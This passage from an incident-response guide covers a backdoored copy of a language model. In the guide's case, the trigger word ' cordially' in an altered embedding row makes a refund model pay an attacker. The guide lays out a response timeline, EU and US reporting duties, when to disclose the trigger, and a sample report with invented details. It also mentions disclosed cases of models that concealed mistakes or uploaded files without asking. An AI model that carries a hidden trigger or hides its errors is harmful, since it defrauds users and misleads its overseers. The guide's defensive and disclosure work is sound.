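| 4:00 | An isolated copy reads the 41 emails without the word | It approves 12 instead of 38, and 24 of the refunds share two bank accounts; the level rises to high |
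| 5:00 | The team looks for derived models | A quantised copy in a call-centre trial has a share of 0.98, so the team withdraws it |
| 6:00 | The team switches to an earlier version from the original developer | It drafts replies but has no access to refunds |
| 9:00 | The team compares all the weights with the fine-tuner's release | Two matrices in the early layers also differ |
| 11:00 | The team restores the row in a test copy | With the word present, the copy still approves 25 of the 41 refunds |
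| 26:00 | The fine-tuner's own files pass the intake checks and backdoor tests | The team now has a candidate replacement |
| 30:00 | The replacement reads the 41 emails and 300 new pairs | It approves 12 of the 41, and the word changes no decisions |
| 32:00 | The replacement enters service | It recommends refunds, and staff approve each one |
| Day 9 | The team reviews the first week | The model can pay refunds of up to £10 |
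| Day 23 | The second watch period ends without a problem | The limit returns to £50 |

The team disabled the refund tool before it knew whether the altered embedding row had any effect. The resulting delay took up staff time, but if the team had waited for the test at 4:00, the model could have kept paying the attacker all morning.

The test at 11:00 ruled out the simplest repair, which was to restore the row. With the row restored, the model would still have approved about twice as many of those refunds as the clean version. Another embedding scan would have passed the model, because every row in its embedding table now matched the fine-tuner's.

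## Telling the provider, other users and the authorities

The adopter in Case B has fixed its own refund system, but anyone else who downloaded the reposter's file still has the backdoor. The law may not require the adopter to warn them, because most reporting duties depend on how much harm an incident causes, and this one cost at most £1,300.

### Whom to tell, and in what order

| Recipient | When | What to send |
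|---|---|---|
| The adopter's lawyers and, if money has moved, its bank | Within an hour | The payments and accounts involved |
| Regulators with a legal deadline | Before the shortest deadline | The known facts, marked as incomplete |
| The hosting site, and whoever made the last clean version | The same day | The full model report (see below) |
| The provider | The same day, unless it is a suspect | The full model report |
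| The national cyber agency | Within a day or two | The report, plus any signs of other victims |
| Customers | Once the adopter knows how the incident affected them | What happened to their data or money |
| Other users | After the hosting site has had a chance to act | File hashes first, and the trigger later |

In Case B the provider is the reposter, who may have planted the backdoor and could delete the repository after a warning. The adopter should therefore save a copy of the repository and contact the hosting site first. The adopter should also tell the fine-tuner that someone is distributing an altered copy of its model.

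An ordinary defect needs much less. In Case A, the adopter could report the leftover token to the developer. If a glitch token bypasses safety rules, the report should go privately to the developer's security contact.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of roles, the legal team is accountable for external communication, the communications team carries it out, and engineers are only informed. This works for a press statement, but an engineer should write the report on the model because recipients need exact token numbers and hashes.

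### When EU law requires a report

Finding a strange embedding row does not in itself start any of the deadlines below.

| Law | Who reports | When a model anomaly would trigger it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | A tampered model seriously harms someone's health, or makes a recruitment system discriminate illegally | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
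| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | It severely disrupts a service, or causes considerable damage or loss | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | It causes an incident that meets the law's thresholds for "major" | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 after discovery; updates follow |
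| GDPR | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | A hidden command sends customer records to an outsider | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer of a digital product | Somebody exploits a backdoor in a product the adopter sells | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later |

Case B would probably trigger none of these. Handling refunds is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, the loss was small, and nobody's personal data leaked. If the word "cordially" had made the model reveal another customer's address, the GDPR deadline would have applied, and the adopter might also have had to tell that customer.

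*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) recommends working out in advance which of these laws apply to each AI system, though it leaves out the Cyber Resilience Act. This is especially important for a bank, which could have only four hours to report. NIS2 is a directive, so the adopter also needs to check the national law that implements it. The adopter should also check whether the Commission's 2025 proposal for a 96-hour GDPR deadline has taken effect.

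#### The AI Act's delayed start

Under the AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, has one developed, or substantially modifies one (DLA Piper, 2025), so the term doesn't mean whoever supplied the weights. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on downloaded weights is therefore likely to be that system's provider and to have the duty to report. A bank that uses a finished system is a deployer and must tell the provider about a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours to do so, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). DLA Piper says deployers that cannot reach the provider should cooperate with the authority themselves.

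These duties have little practical effect yet. In *AI Act* (2025), which announced the draft guidance, the European Commission expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. Article 73 took effect then, but a July amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not yet set up their authorities.

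Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. An adopter who has to replace a tampered model after the relevant date should ask a lawyer whether the replacement counts as a significant design change.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Restoring a suspect embedding row could well count as such a change, which is another reason to work on a copy.

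The report normally goes to the national authority in the country where the incident happened. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office will receive reports about systems under its exclusive supervision, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model. Most adopters of outside weights will therefore deal with a national authority. Under Article 73, firms that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

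#### Products that contain a model

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover adopters who sell software containing a model, but not those who only run the model internally. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is debatable whether weights alone count. A backdoor exploited through the finished product fits the law more easily, because the product contains code.

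### Duties that fall on developers

Some well-known AI reporting laws do not apply to ordinary adopters:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report them within 72 hours from 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

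Downloading a model or giving it a modest amount of extra training does not make an adopter a frontier developer. California also accepts reports from the public, but its definition of a critical safety incident involves dangers such as death, injury or catastrophic risk, so few anomalous embeddings would qualify.

The EU places a separate reporting duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission published a reporting template for these developers in November 2025. An adopter who finds a defect in such a model can help the developer meet this duty by quickly sending it a precise report.

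#### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Some developers also disclose problems voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, covers unexpected or concerning behaviour in models at OpenAI. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

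The first six reports concerned models that had, for example, concealed mistakes or uploaded files to public websites without asking. A backdoor that a reposter added to a copy of gpt-oss would be a different kind of problem, because it would not come from OpenAI's training. The process also starts with employees, so an adopter should use OpenAI's security contact instead. Even the fastest track takes six business days, which is too long to leave other users of a tampered file unwarned.

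### Where defects in weights are recorded

No single register covers defects in model weights. The CVE system gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number that security tools can look up. Flaws in the programs that load models fit this system easily, but practice is less settled for the weights themselves.

In 2024, the backdoor that an attacker had slipped into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, received the number CVE-2024-3094. A backdoor in a model developer's official release would be similar. A malicious copy on a reposter's account is closer to malware, which usually gets no CVE number, and an ordinary glitch token probably would not qualify unless it breached a security control. The adopter can ask the developer or a national response team for a number but should not wait for one. Copies of a model circulate under many names, so the file's hash identifies it more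 reliably than a CVE number does.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies that include research demonstrations. It has categories for supply-chain compromise and poisoned models, so an adopter can use its terms to help recipients classify a finding. MITRE also runs a scheme that collects reports of real AI incidents and shares them with its members in anonymised form, so an adopter can warn others without revealing that it was a victim. The adopter still has to ask the hosting site to remove the file, because the scheme exists to share lessons about attacks.

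Hugging Face lets anyone report a repository, but its moderation documentation says doing so opens a public discussion. An adopter should therefore send the trigger privately to the company's security team and use the public form, if at all, only to say the file is unsafe. The site can act quickly when the evidence is clear, and it had disabled the five malicious GGUF repositories within three days of Malspark's scan. A statistical anomaly is harder for its staff to judge, so the report should include a test they can repeat.

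### Whether to publish the trigger

Once other adopters know the trigger, they can block it and search their logs for it. They can also test quantised or merged versions, whose hashes differ from the original's. Keeping the trigger secret gives no protection against the person who planted the backdoor, who already knows it. But publishing the trigger also tells other criminals how to use the backdoor, including against adopters who have not seen the warning.

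A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose publication leads a share *a* of affected adopters to block the trigger promptly, and increases the risk to each of the others by a fraction *c*. If all the adopters face similar losses, publication reduces the total expected harm only if:

(1 − a)(1 + c) < 1, which is the same as c < a / (1 − a)

If 30% of adopters act on the warning, publication helps only if it raises the risk to the other 70% by less than 43%. The increase could easily exceed that limit if only one criminal knew the trigger beforehand. If 80% act, publication helps unless it makes the risk to the other 20% more than five times as high. Private warnings are the best first step because they reach adopters without informing many attackers.

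Once the adopter names the file, anyone who can download both it and a clean version can compare them and find the altered row, and so the trigger, within minutes. A long delay before publishing the trigger therefore gives little protection and mostly hurts adopters who lack the skill to make the comparison.

For a planted backdoor, a reasonable sequence is:

1. Tell the hosting site, the maker of the last clean version and any known adopters privately, including the trigger.
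2. When the site disables the file, or after three days at most, publish its hashes and advise people to stop using it.
3. Publish the trigger about a week later, or immediately if attackers are already using it widely.

These suggested periods are shorter than those for most software flaws because users can switch to a clean copy without waiting for a repair. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Ninety days is more suitable for an accidental glitch token that bypasses safety rules, since the developer has to find a fix and withdrawing the model would be excessive.

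### A short model report

A recipient should be able to reproduce the finding without asking for more information. The example below describes Case B, and all its details are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Contact and sharing limits | Security team, with a phone number; recipients may share this only with people who need it to protect their systems |
| Affected file | Repository name, exact commit, file name and SHA-256 hash |
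| Reference | The fine-tuner's release, with its commit and hash |
| Token | Number 58213, " cordially" with a leading space; bytes 20 63 6F 72 64 69 61 6C 6C 79 |
| Difference in the weights | This embedding row moved by 0.42 and no other row changed; two matrices in the early layers also differ |
| Test set-up | Software version, chat template, system prompt, temperature and random seed |
| Steps | Run 50 made-up refund requests with the word, then the same requests with "politely" in its place |
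| Result | 46 approvals with the word and 15 without; the reference model approves 15 both times |
| Real use | 41 emails over three weeks; 24 suspicious refunds to two bank accounts |
| Temporary protection | Withdraw the file; if that is impossible, turn off its tools and send messages containing the word to a person |
| Unknowns | Who changed the file, and whether it has other triggers |

The report includes the token's bytes because email programs and web forms often remove a leading space, which can turn the token into a different one. It also includes the counts, because a recipient who tries the trigger only once and sees nothing could wrongly dismiss the report.

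The test requests should use invented emails because real ones contain customers' personal data. The report should say that the file differs from the fine-tuner's version, which anyone can check. It shouldn't accuse the reposter of planting a backdoor, because the adopter can't yet prove that and somebody else may have broken into the reposter's account.

The adopter should send the report even if some fields are blank. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, and the same approach works for voluntary warnings. The file's hash and a contact are enough for a hosting site to start investigating.
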